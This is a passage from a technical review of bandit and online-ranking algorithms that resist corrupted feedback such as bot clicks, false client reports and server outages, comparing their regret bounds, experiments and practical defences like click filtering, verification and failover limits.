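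In the formal model, fake users base their actions on earlier rounds and commit before the current ranking appears, but real bots load the page first. This doesn't matter for FAR, which makes no random choices. FORC picks its level at random, so it may be weaker against real bots than its bound suggests.

### Ruling out items for each position

*Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* studies a service that shows a list of m items out of N and earns a reward of 1 if the reader clicks on any of them. The attacker sees the list and the reader's response, then changes the feedback. Changing the feedback for several items in the same round uses only one unit of the attacker's budget C.

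The paper adapts elimination by keeping a separate set of rejected items for each position. The algorithm rules an item out for position k once k other items have intervals entirely above its own. For example, an article clearly worse than two others can no longer appear first or second, but it can still appear third. For each position, the algorithm picks the permitted item with the fewest observations.

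CascadeRKC, the version that needs to know C, combines this rule with a fast and a slow copy. CascadeRAC doesn't need C and uses about log T copies. With probability at least 1 − δ, their regret is at most of order

- mNC log²(NT/δ) · Σ 1/Δ for CascadeRKC, and
- m[NC log(NT/δ) + log T] log(NT/δ) · Σ 1/Δ for CascadeRAC.

The sums cover the items outside the best list, and Δ is an item's gap to the worst item in that list.

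Like the original fast–slow race, this design assumes that the attacker acts before the algorithm picks a copy. In the paper's definition, however, the attacker sees the list before acting and can sometimes tell from it that the slow copy is running. The guarantee therefore seems to hold only against a weaker attacker.

One set of tests used 500 invented items with click probabilities between 0 and 0.5, lists of five items, and a million rounds. Others used film ratings from MovieLens, restaurant ratings from Yelp and search clicks from Yandex. The attacker deleted clicks on every item except the least attractive one. In the periodic attack, the attacker did this in the first 10,000 of every 100,000 rounds, and in the early attack, in the first tenth of the run. The baselines were RBA, an algorithm designed for adversarial rewards, and three versions of UCB for the cascade model.

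| Test | Regret of CascadeRKC | Regret of CascadeRAC | Regret of the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented items, periodic attack | 2,499 | 4,930 | 23,290 |
| Invented items, early attack | 68,876 | 72,468 | 81,415 |
| MovieLens, periodic attack | 4,246 | 51,246 | 79,645 |
| MovieLens, early attack | 24,327 | 66,342 | 92,246 |

Both algorithms beat the baselines in every row, but the early attack greatly worsened their performance. With invented items, CascadeRAC's regret was 79% below the best baseline's under the periodic attack, but only 11% below it under the early one. The paper says the advantage is even larger under the early attack, which isn't true against the best baseline.

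These attacks are also less dangerous than the number of altered rounds suggests. The least attractive of the 500 invented items had a click probability of around 0.001, so deleting clicks on the other items made nearly all items look equally bad rather than making a bad item look good. In the periodic test, each item had only about 100 observations when the first burst ended, too few for the paper's intervals to rule anything out.

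The slow copy probably contributed little to CascadeRKC's result. C was somewhat below 100,000 in this test, and if the algorithm received that value, its slow copy ran only about a dozen times in a million rounds. Both algorithms again beat the baselines in further tests with attacks on 5%, 20% and 50% of rounds. The paper describes no test without an attack, so it doesn't show how much the protection reduces performance on clean data.

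### Medians of groups of clicks

In *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption*, Ghaffari, Sitaraman and colleagues (2025) tested CascadeRAC on clean data and found that it consistently performed worst of the algorithms they compared. Their own algorithm, M²UCB-V, doesn't eliminate items. The definition of C is the same, but the proof assumes that the attacker decides in advance which records to alter.

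The algorithm replaces each item's average click rate with an estimate that a few altered records can hardly move:

1. Divide the item's records at random into groups.
2. Take the median of each group, which is 1 if more than half the records are clicks and 0 otherwise.
3. Average the medians and calculate which click rate would produce that average.
4. Add a UCB bonus, which is smaller for click rates near 0 or 1, and show the items with the highest totals.

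If an item has at least 10C records, the altered ones are very unlikely to form a majority in any group. When C is unknown, M²UCB-V runs versions with C set to 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on, and drops those that clearly do worse. The regret is at most of order NC + N log(T)/Δ. When C is zero, this bound has the best possible dependence on T and the gap Δ.

The medians are a serious problem for news articles, because most readers don't click. At a click-through rate of 5%, only about one group of nine records in 30,000 has a majority of clicks. The proof requires groups of about 140 records for an article with 10,000 displays, and practically no group of that size would have a majority of clicks. The estimate would then be zero for articles with rates of both 4% and 5%, so the algorithm couldn't tell them apart. This difficulty appears in the regret bound only as a constant that becomes enormous when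 clicks are rare.

Ghaffari and colleagues tested the algorithm on 529 restaurants from a Yelp search for pizza in Philadelphia, 500 films from MovieLens and 500 artists from the music site LastFM. They calculated click probabilities from users' ratings and simulated 40,000 rounds with lists of ten. The attack started in the first round and reversed every observed result, click or no click, for between 0% and 25% of the run.

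In a set of runs that the paper calls representative, M²UCB-V's regret was 91.60% lower than CascadeRAC's, 97.35% lower than the unprotected CascadeUCB-V's, and 98.41% lower than CascadeCBARBAR's. CascadeCBARBAR, a list algorithm related to BARBAR, took longer to recover because it updates its choices only at the end of each epoch.

Without an attack, M²UCB-V was among the best algorithms. FTRL, a best-of-both-worlds method, also did very well on clean data, but it performed worst on all three datasets once the attack covered more than 5% of rounds. CascadeRAC slightly outperformed M²UCB-V on LastFM when the attack covered 20% or more of rounds.

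The theory doesn't explain these simulation results, including the good ones on clean data. In the tests with an attack, C was at least 2,000 and there were at least 500 items, so NC was at least a million, far more than the 40,000 rounds in the run. The bound is no more informative on clean data, because the formula for unknown C multiplies N log(T)/Δ by 440,000, which gives more than two billion for 500 items and 40,000 rounds. The paper's claim of optimal regret concerns how the loss grows over very long runs.

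### When varied readers protect a simple rule

Personalised systems often predict a reward as a weighted sum of d features, as LinUCB does. In *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020) study attackers who see the algorithm's choice before altering its reward.

For a fixed set of options, robust phased elimination works in phases that double in length. In each phase it tries a small set of options, each at least a minimum number of times, whose features together give good information about all the weights. It then estimates the weights from that phase's data alone and drops options with much lower predictions, using a wider margin to allow for C. Ignoring logarithms, the regret is at most of order √(dT) + d^(3/2)C if C is known. If C is unknown, the bound has an extra C² term and holds only for C up to roughly √T.

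Bogunovic and colleagues' most surprising result concerns a greedy rule that fits the weights by ordinary least squares and always shows the option with the highest prediction. The rule never explores and has no built-in defence against attacks, yet they prove that it is robust without knowing C if the features vary enough. Readers with different interests lead the rule to show different articles, so it keeps receiving genuine data about every weight.

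The protection depends on λ₀, which measures how much the features of the chosen options vary in the direction where they vary least. After t rounds, an attacker with budget C can shift the predictions by an amount of order C/(λ₀t). Over all T rounds, this adds regret of order C log(T)/λ₀. The paper assumes that feature vectors have length at most 1, so λ₀ can't be larger than 1/d, where d is the number of features. With 20 features and 20,000 rounds, each unit of corruption could therefore add about 200 to the regret, before constants.

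The theorem also requires the features to vary randomly on every visit. Visits from real readers may vary in this way, but a botnet can send thousands of visits with the same invented browsing history. Bogunovic and colleagues do not analyse attackers who alter both rewards and features, a case they leave to future work.

One simulation used 25 options, 5,000 rounds and a C of 50. Under an attack that reversed the sign of the expected rewards, the greedy rule's regret was still growing steadily at the end when the features had no added random variation. With enough variation, the regret had almost stopped growing.

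Another test offered 30 randomly chosen MovieLens films in each of 20,000 rounds, with a C of 150. The greedy rule recovered from every attack, as did LinUCB and Thompson sampling, which the theorem doesn't cover. Bogunovic and colleagues don't claim their attacks were the best possible, and say stronger ones might make regret grow in proportion to T.

### Giving uncertain observations less weight

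*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) presents CW-OFUL, an algorithm that doesn't need varied readers. It works like LinUCB but gives less weight to a reward if its features are unusual in the data so far. Such rewards have the most influence on the estimate, so an attacker gains the most by altering those clicks.

CW-OFUL uses the features of each option it shows to calculate an uncertainty u, which also determines the exploration bonus. It then weights the reward by min(1, α/u), where the designer sets the threshold α. An altered reward can shift the estimate by at most α times the size of the change, measured in the units of the algorithm's confidence intervals. Changes totalling C can therefore shift it by at most αC. If α is proportional to √d/C, the confidence intervals stay about as wide as they would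 be without an attack.

In the earlier example with a single feature, ten bots with a feature value of 3 raised the estimated click rate from 0.05 to 0.073. Suppose CW-OFUL has data equivalent to 1,000 fully weighted readers with a value of 1, and α is about 0.032. Another ordinary reader would get a weight of 1, but each bot gets only about a third. The estimate rises to (50 + 10)/(1,000 + 30), or 0.058, about the same as if the bots had looked like ordinary readers. The weighting doesn't detect bots, so it also gives less weight to real readers with unusual interests.

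When C is known, CW-OFUL's regret is at most of order d√T + dC, ignoring logarithms, and no algorithm can do much better. He and colleagues cite a bound with a corruption term of dC√T for the algorithm in *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*. For ten features (d), a million rounds (T) and a C of 500, this term is five million, compared with 5,000 for CW-OFUL.

If C is unknown, the designer has to guess a limit. With a guess of √T, which is 1,000 for a million rounds, regret has the same order as on clean data if the true C is below the guess, but there is no useful guarantee if C is above it. He et al. prove that this weakness is unavoidable. If an algorithm's regret on clean data is at most R, an attack with a budget of order R/d can make its regret grow in proportion to T. If the attacker has to act before the algorithm chooses, a method that selects among several guesses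 restores the bound of d√T + dC even when C is unknown. The paper supports these claims with proofs, not simulations.

### Whether the attacks were hard enough

In every simulation with published attack details, the researchers who designed the defence also chose the attack, sometimes taking it from earlier work.

| Algorithm | Was the attack timed to the defence? | Largest possible C as a share of T | Cost on clean data |
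|---|---|---|---|
| CascadeRKC, CascadeRAC | No | 5% to 50% | CascadeRAC was the worst in the tests by Ghaffari and colleagues |
| M²UCB-V | No | 0% to 25% | Among the best in the same tests |
| Greedy rule | No | 0.75% to 3% | Very low regret on MovieLens |
| Robust phased elimination | Yes | About 0.4% | The bound has the usual order |

Only the attack on robust phased elimination was timed to the defence. The test used 50 options, five features, 40,000 rounds and a C of 150. The algorithm begins with a large assumed budget, so an early attack would achieve little. Bogunovic and colleagues therefore waited until the assumed budget fell below the true one, then lowered the rewards of the best remaining options so that the algorithm might eliminate them.

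Robust phased elimination, LinUCB and Thompson sampling had similar average regret at the end. In the two worst of the ten runs, however, the regret of LinUCB and Thompson sampling kept growing steadily, while that of robust phased elimination levelled off. The theorem for unknown C does not cover this success, because with these settings it allows a total corruption of only about 0.05, less than a single altered click.

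A simulated attack measures only the loss it causes, and a different attack with the same budget might do more damage. The tests of CascadeRKC and CascadeRAC didn't include an attacker who saved the budget for lists from a slow copy, which is the obvious way to exploit their design. The tests on ranked lists also used a fixed set of items. On a news site, each new article gives the attacker another chance to strike while there is little genuine data about it.

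A small number of runs can also miss rare failures. The published results for CascadeRKC and CascadeRAC are averages over ten runs. If an attack succeeded completely in one run out of fifty, ten runs would miss it 82% of the time.

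## Which defences could work in a running service

The better robust algorithms keep the loss roughly proportional to the corruption budget C. Whether that is good enough depends on how large C can get on a real service. The operator can estimate this from the share of traffic that comes from bots.

### From bot traffic to a corruption budget

Suppose a news page has a million displays, 1% of them go to bots, and the two leading articles differ by 0.01 in click-through rate. Each bot visit adds at most 1 to C, so C can reach 10,000. A guarantee that the loss is at most C is useless here, because an algorithm that always showed the worse article would lose 10,000 clicks and still meet it.

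With a bot share b, C can reach bT, while the largest possible loss is ΔT. A bound linear in C is therefore informative only while b is below the gap Δ. If the bound multiplies C by a constant, b must be below Δ divided by that constant. For elimination with widened intervals, for example, the proved bound on the loss from corruption is 8C for each worse arm, so the bot share would have to be below 0.125% in this example.

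Suppose bots account for a share b of each article's views, always click on B and never click on A. The recorded click rates are then (1 − b)p_A for A and (1 − b)p_B + b for B, so B is ahead once b exceeds Δ/(1 + Δ), which is 0.99% here. Collecting more data with the same share of bots will not correct the order. *Collaborative Linear Bandits with Adversarial Agents* (Mitra, Adibi and colleagues, 2022) cites a matching theorem, which states that if an attacker can bias the reward in any round with probability η, every algorithm has regret of at least order ηT in some cases.

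Bots that only withhold clicks on A must make up more than 20% of traffic to reverse the order. At 1% of traffic, they add only about 500 to C.

BARBAT's bound is useful only if the bot share is below the gap, but that may not be enough, because the bound also contains the term log²(T)/Δ. For a million displays, this term is about 19,000 before constants, which already exceeds the largest possible loss. For ten million displays, the term is about 26,000 and the largest possible loss is 100,000, so the bound can be useful.

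A site also has to calculate bots' share of traffic separately for each article and period. If all the bots in the example arrive in one hour and readers are spread evenly over the day, bots make up about a fifth of that hour's traffic. The daily average would be badly misleading for an article that stays on the page for only a few hours.

The result for servers is very different. If a service gets 1,000 requests a second and normally answers 95% in time, a complete outage of 60 seconds loses 57,000 timely answers, so C = 57,000, or 0.066% of the day's 86.4 million requests. Outages this short are realistic. Help Net Security's *DDoS attacks hit record scale as 1 Tbps+ campaigns become more common* (2026) reports that many attacks in the first half of 2026 lasted less than a minute.

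If the second-best server answers 85% in time, C would equal the loss from always using that server only if the outage lasted about two and a half hours a day. Even an outage as long as the 49.7-hour attack that Cloudflare recorded would affect 6.6% of a month's requests, which is less than the 10% gap.

But a small C does little for the users who got no answer. An algorithm designed to tolerate a corruption of 57,000 can also let a full minute of real failures pass before it reacts. A news site therefore has to reduce C before its algorithm learns from the data, while a service choosing between servers mainly has to react quickly to outages without treating every bad report as real.

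### Filtering clicks

The smaller the gap, the more bots a click filter has to catch. If bots make up 5% of traffic and the gap is 0.01, the filter must catch at least 81% of them to keep the worse article from moving ahead. For a gap of 0.001, it must catch about 98%.

Published error rates are scarce and come from advertising. *When Ad Networks Misbehave* (2026) tested a set of rules for recognising ad fraud in logs from Android apps. After researchers added rules suggested by a language model, which they had checked by hand, the classifier caught 91 of 100 fraudulent logs, up from 79, and flagged none of 100 benign ones. If a news site's filter did equally well, it would cut C from 10,000 to 900, which is about 0.09% of displays.

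The test is too small to show that such a filter would spare real readers. It produced no false alarms in 100 logs, but the true rate could still be around 3%, which would mean discarding nearly 30,000 of the 990,000 genuine displays. The study concerns fraud by ad networks, and a botnet built to imitate readers may be harder to catch.

A live test of another filter gives some idea of what a service loses by blocking traffic. *Uncertainty Modeling for Multi-Objective RTA Interception with Distillation Acceleration* (2025) describes the filter, which blocks low-quality advertising traffic. Over seven days, the click-fraud rate fell by 3.59% relative to the control group. Clicks fell by 3.78% and daily users by 4.11%, but the number of users who converted (did what the advertiser wanted) fell by only 0.72%. The paper concludes that the filter mostly removed low-quality and fraudulent traffic.

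That conclusion is reasonable for an advertiser but not for a news site, which also serves readers who never buy anything. If 10% of clicks were fraudulent before the test, the published percentages would mean that about four fifths of the clicks the filter removed were not classed as fraud. A relative reduction of 3.59% would also lower a bot share of 1% to only about 0.96%.

A site's filter should discard the whole of a suspicious visit, including the record that the article was displayed. If it deletes only the click, the system counts the display as a visitor who chose not to click. An article with a true click rate of 5% would appear to have a rate of 3.75% if the filter wrongly deleted a quarter of its clicks, and would fall behind a rival at 4%. The filter should also examine visits without clicks, or it will miss every bot that deliberately withholds them.

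### Limits, delays and rewards that cost money to fake

A site can limit how many clicks it counts from one address or account. If it counts only one click per article from each address, 10,000 fake clicks on an article require 10,000 addresses. This stops someone with a few rented servers, but not a customer of a residential proxy network. At the BADBOX 2.0 proxy price given earlier, 10,000 visits would cost about $27 if each used one megabyte.

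Address limits also affect real readers, because a household, an office or many customers of a mobile operator may share one address. Limits per account are stronger if accounts cost money or take time to establish, but they exclude clicks from readers who aren't logged in.

A service can also hold clicks back for an hour before the algorithm uses them. This gives the filter time to detect, for example, that one address visited hundreds of unrelated pages. The delay also makes it harder for an attacker to see which clicks counted. On a page with 100,000 displays an hour and a gap of 0.01 in click rate, the service loses at most 1,000 clicks to an hour's delay each time the best article changes. A service choosing between servers cannot wait that long, because at 1,000 requests a second, an hour of using a dead server would cause 3.6 million failures.

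Shops can use purchases instead of clicks as the reward, because fake purchases cost more. But purchases are rarer, so the gap between products' rates is smaller. If one in twenty people who click buys something, click rates of 5% and 4% become purchase rates of 0.25% and 0.20%. The algorithm then needs about 20 times as many displays to tell the products apart, even if its intervals account for how rare purchases are. With the simpler intervals used earlier, it needs 400 times as many.

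The smaller gap also lets fewer fake rewards reverse the order. After 100,000 displays of each product, an attacker needs about 1,000 fake clicks or 50 fake purchases. The clicks cost about $3 at the proxy price above, and the purchases cost $250 if the attacker loses $5 on each in fees and unsold goods. The $250 cost could deter a prankster, but perhaps not a seller promoting an expensive product.

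Reading time gives less protection, because a bot can keep a page open for two minutes at almost no cost.

### Learning from a few verified rewards

*Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that can check the true reward in some rounds, through a secure connection or an audit. The main attacker in the paper sees the chosen arm and its reward, and can then change the reward to any value between 0 and 1.

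Rangi and colleagues prove that under this limit an attacker must make a total change of at least order log T, rather than √(log T), to control UCB, because UCB keeps returning to every arm. This is still a very small change, so they add verification.

Their simplest algorithm, Secure-ETC, works in two phases:

1. Explore the arms and verify every reward, until the evidence identifies the best arm with an error probability of at most 1/T.
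2. Pull that arm for the rest of the run and ignore all further rewards.

Fake rewards in the second phase have no effect because the algorithm no longer learns from them. Regret stays at the usual order of log(T)/Δ for each worse arm, however much the attacker changes. The expected number of verifications is of order log(T)/Δ² for each worse arm. The paper also proves that an algorithm needs at least order log T verifications to keep this regret. Secure-UCB gives similar guarantees without separate phases, so it avoids the small risk that exploration never ends.

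Because of the 1/Δ² factor, Secure-ETC needs far more verification when the gap is small. With the elimination intervals used earlier and ten million rounds, it would need about 13,400 verified requests to each of two servers with a gap of 0.10. For two articles with a gap of 0.01, it would need about 1.3 million verified displays of each, which together make up more than a quarter of all traffic. Secure-ETC also commits to one arm permanently, which is unsuitable when a server may fail or news articles go out of date.

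If the number of verifications is limited and the attacker is not, full recovery is impossible. Rangi and colleagues therefore limit the attacker too, and propose Secure-BARBAR, which divides the verifications equally among the arms. It calculates a trusted average for each arm from the verified rewards and limits how far later estimates can move from that average. Ignoring logarithms and the number of arms, its regret is at most of order C or T/√B, whichever is smaller, where B is the number of verifications. The proof assumes that the attacker acts before the algorithm chooses an arm, but a click bot acts afterwards.

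With 5,000 verified rewards per arm and a 1% error probability, the allowance for sampling error alone lets Secure-BARBAR's estimates move by 0.023 from the trusted average. This margin works well for servers whose success rates differ by 0.10, but an attacker could reverse the order of two articles whose rates differ by 0.01 while staying within the permitted range.

A service choosing between servers can verify a client's report by sending its own request. It is much less clear what would count as a verified click on a news site. An audit may show that a click was fake, but not whether a real reader would have clicked. Rangi and colleagues leave this kind of partial verification to future work.

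A site could use paying subscribers as trusted readers. Their tastes may differ from those of other visitors, so their clicks would work better as an alarm than as the only data the system learns from. If an article is shown to subscribers 100,000 times and 4% of those displays get a click, chance variation in that rate is about 0.06 percentage points. If the article's click rate among everyone else suddenly rises by a full percentage point while the subscribers' rate stays the same, the site has good reason to look for bots.

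### Limiting the number of dishonest sources

Mitra and colleagues limit the share of sources that lie instead of the total change to the rewards, and let those sources send anything they like in every round. In their model, M agents face the same choice and report to a central server, and a share α of them, less than half, is dishonest. The algorithm works in phases:

1. The server divides the testing of the remaining arms among the agents.
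2. Each agent sends back an estimate of how rewards depend on the arms' features.
3. The server combines the estimates with a method that a minority of extreme values can't move far.
4. It widens the confidence intervals to allow for the dishonest agents, then drops arms that are clearly worse.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, each honest agent's regret is at most of order (α + 1/√M)√(dT), where d is the number of features. With 100 agents, ten of them dishonest, this is a fifth of the bound for an agent working alone. The algorithm must be given α. The paper also proves that regret of order α√T is unavoidable.

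Using a median can limit the effect of false clicks if they come from only a few groups of visitors, but not if they are spread evenly across all groups. Suppose a site calculates article B's click rate separately for visitors from each of 100 internet providers, and the true rate is 4% everywhere. If every visitor from ten of the providers is a bot that clicks on B, the average rises to 13.6% but the median stays near 4%. If the same number of bots is spread evenly over all 100 providers, the rate for each provider rises to 13.6%, and so does the median.

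Residential proxies make the second case easy to arrange. The model is therefore a better fit for data centres or regional systems that each make many choices than for readers who click once and leave. It also requires some control over who can become an agent, since a botnet that can register unlimited accounts could become the majority of agents.

### Checking reports about servers

A service can compare clients' reports with its own probes. If a healthy server fails 5% of requests at random, three probes in a row fail only about once in 8,000 tries, so the service can confirm a dead server within seconds. Small differences in success rate take much longer to confirm. By the usual statistical standards, the service needs about 430 probes of each server to distinguish success rates of 95% and 90%. Bots that report small differences are therefore the hardest to expose with probes.

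Meier and colleagues acknowledge that checking signals slows reactions. A sensible compromise is for client reports to trigger immediate probes, and for the service to stop using the server if the probes fail or if reports from many independent places agree that there is a fault. Client reports are still needed because a probe from a data centre will miss a fault between a home internet provider and the server.

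For Pytheas, Meier and colleagues suggest another check: looking at how throughput varies among clients in the same group. If a few clients report poor results while most report good ones, those few are either lying or in the wrong group, and the system can treat them separately so that they don't affect the rest. In a flood, most of the server's clients report failures, so this check doesn't delay the switch.

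The comparison works best if clients report more than once. One failed session proves nothing when 5% of honest sessions fail. Five failures in a row would be extremely unlikely by chance, but a viewer with bad Wi-Fi could have them too. It is therefore better to treat such reports separately than to delete them, so that a real viewer still gets help.

Meier and colleagues propose a broader safeguard, a supervisor that runs alongside the fast decision system, which they call the driver. The driver sends the supervisor its current state, such as how congested the network is. The supervisor compares this state with a model of plausible states, estimates the risk that someone is feeding the driver false signals, and returns a range of permitted changes. The driver can act immediately within that range.

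For Blink, a supervisor could use the round-trip times of many flows to predict when retransmissions should occur after a real failure. An attacker without access to those flows would struggle to imitate the pattern. Meier and colleagues only outline this proposal. They leave the design of the model and of the interface between driver and supervisor as open questions and report no tests. The check also has to be automatic, because Yoachimik and Pacheco found that 71% of HTTP attacks ended in under ten minutes, too soon for people to respond.

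### Limiting the damage from one decision

Even a service's own checks can be wrong. In October 2025, a software defect started a long outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in Northern Virginia. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a system that checks the health of load balancers started using new machines before their network settings had reached them. Checks failed even though the load balancers and the servers behind them were healthy. Automatic failover then took working capacity out of service, and customers left with too little capacity got connection errors.

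AWS detected the problem at 6:52 AM. At 9:36 AM, its engineers switched off automatic failover, which brought the healthy capacity back and ended the errors. The company then announced a limit on how much capacity a single load balancer can remove after failed health checks. This is AWS's own account, but it shows how false measurements can cause an outage without a botnet.

Envoy, software that distributes requests among servers, has a similar limit. According to Envoy's *Outlier detection*, it immediately ejects the first server that performs unusually badly, but ejects another only if the share of servers already ejected is below a set limit. *Outlier detection (proto)*, a more recent configuration reference, still lists this setting, along with one for consecutive server errors, which helps against servers that fail quickly.

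The right limit on how many servers the service may remove depends on spare capacity. If ten servers each run at 70% of capacity and the service may remove at most two, the other eight run at 87.5%. If three servers really fail, the limit keeps one failed server in use, and it receives one request in eight. Removing all three would leave the other seven at full capacity, with no room for more traffic.

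The worse a server is, the faster a service should move traffic away from it. Suppose a service with 1,000 requests a second moves them gradually over one minute, so that half of that minute's requests still go to the old server. The service loses 30,000 answers if the old server is dead, but only 1,500 if it is five percentage points worse than the new one. A service should therefore stop using a confirmed dead server at once, spread its load over all the others, and shift traffic gradually only when the difference between servers is small.

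After a service stops using a server, it has to try it again later. Envoy ejects a server for a base time multiplied by the number of times it has been ejected. With a base of 30 seconds, the first ejection lasts 30 seconds and the fifth lasts 150. This stops a faulty server from returning constantly, but an attacker could use five short bursts to keep a server out for seven and a half minutes in total. Meier and colleagues recommend varying the control rules over time as an additional defence.

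Traffic also has to return at a pace the system can handle. In the same AWS outage, a system that manages physical servers tried to reconnect to all of them at once after the original fault was fixed. This took so long that connections timed out and rejoined the queue. Engineers had to limit new work and restart machines, and the reconnection took about three hours.

A service can keep two records for each server, one of whether it works now and one of how well it usually performs. The service should add results from a confirmed outage only to the first record, which it uses to move users to other servers. The failed server then regains its old rank as soon as new probes succeed, which avoids the two-hour delay in the earlier example. If a server fails often, the service should also count the outages in its usual performance, since they affect users whatever the cause.

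When the logging path is overloaded, a service can add test records at a known rate and check how many arrive. If only 700 of 1,000 test clicks reach the learner, a recorded click rate of 3.5% corresponds to a true rate of about 5%. The service should never fill in missing records with zeros. If too few records arrive for a reliable correction, it can pause learning and keep its last ranking.

### Combining defences when attackers adapt

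Attackers will change their bots once a filter starts to catch them. A filter's error rate therefore applies only to the bots it was tested on, and a site needs a second defence against the bots that get through.

A robust learner can be that second line of defence, and the filter can provide the reliable limit on C that the learner requires against click bots. A site that regularly tests its filter can estimate how many bots get through and set the limit accordingly. If the filter catches 91% of 10,000 bots, C is at most 900. If the bots improve and the filter catches only 80%, C rises to 2,000, and intervals designed for 900 are no longer guaranteed to hold.

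The site could choose a higher limit from the start, but the example with a million displays leaves little room to raise it. The proved loss of 8C reaches the maximum possible loss of 10,000 when C is 1,250. With a gap of 0.03, C could be three times as high before this happened. A site may reasonably decide that protecting the order of two almost equally popular articles isn't worthwhile, as long as it can stop a clearly unpopular article from reaching the top.

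Robust learners such as BARBAR, FAR and M²UCB-V are supported by proofs and simulations, whereas Envoy's ejection limit is part of working software. A news site that wants to use a robust learner should therefore first run it on a small share of traffic alongside its current algorithm and measure how many clicks the robust learner loses on ordinary days.

| Entry point | Defence | Main assumption | Evidence | Cost |
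|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake clicks | Filter whole visits, then use a robust learner | The remaining bot share is well below the gap | Small tests of ad filters; proofs and simulations for learners | Lost data from real readers, slower learning |
| Fake clicks in a shop | Use purchases as the reward | Fake purchases cost more than promotion is worth | Arithmetic from assumed prices | At least 20 times as many displays in the example |
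| Withheld clicks | Filter visits without clicks too | These bots differ visibly from readers who don't click | Inference from how sites record displays | Checks on every visit |
| False reports | Compare clients in a group and send probes | Most clients are honest, and probes resemble real requests | Untested proposals by Meier and colleagues; proofs by Mitra and colleagues for a related model | Slower decisions, extra traffic |
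| Flooding a server | Leave after confirmation, limit removals and schedule retries | Other servers have spare capacity | Documentation from Envoy and AWS; worked examples | Some requests still go to bad servers |
| Overloading the logging path | Measure losses with test records and pause learning if necessary | Test records get lost as often as real ones | Inference from how logging works | Extra records, outdated rankings during a pause |
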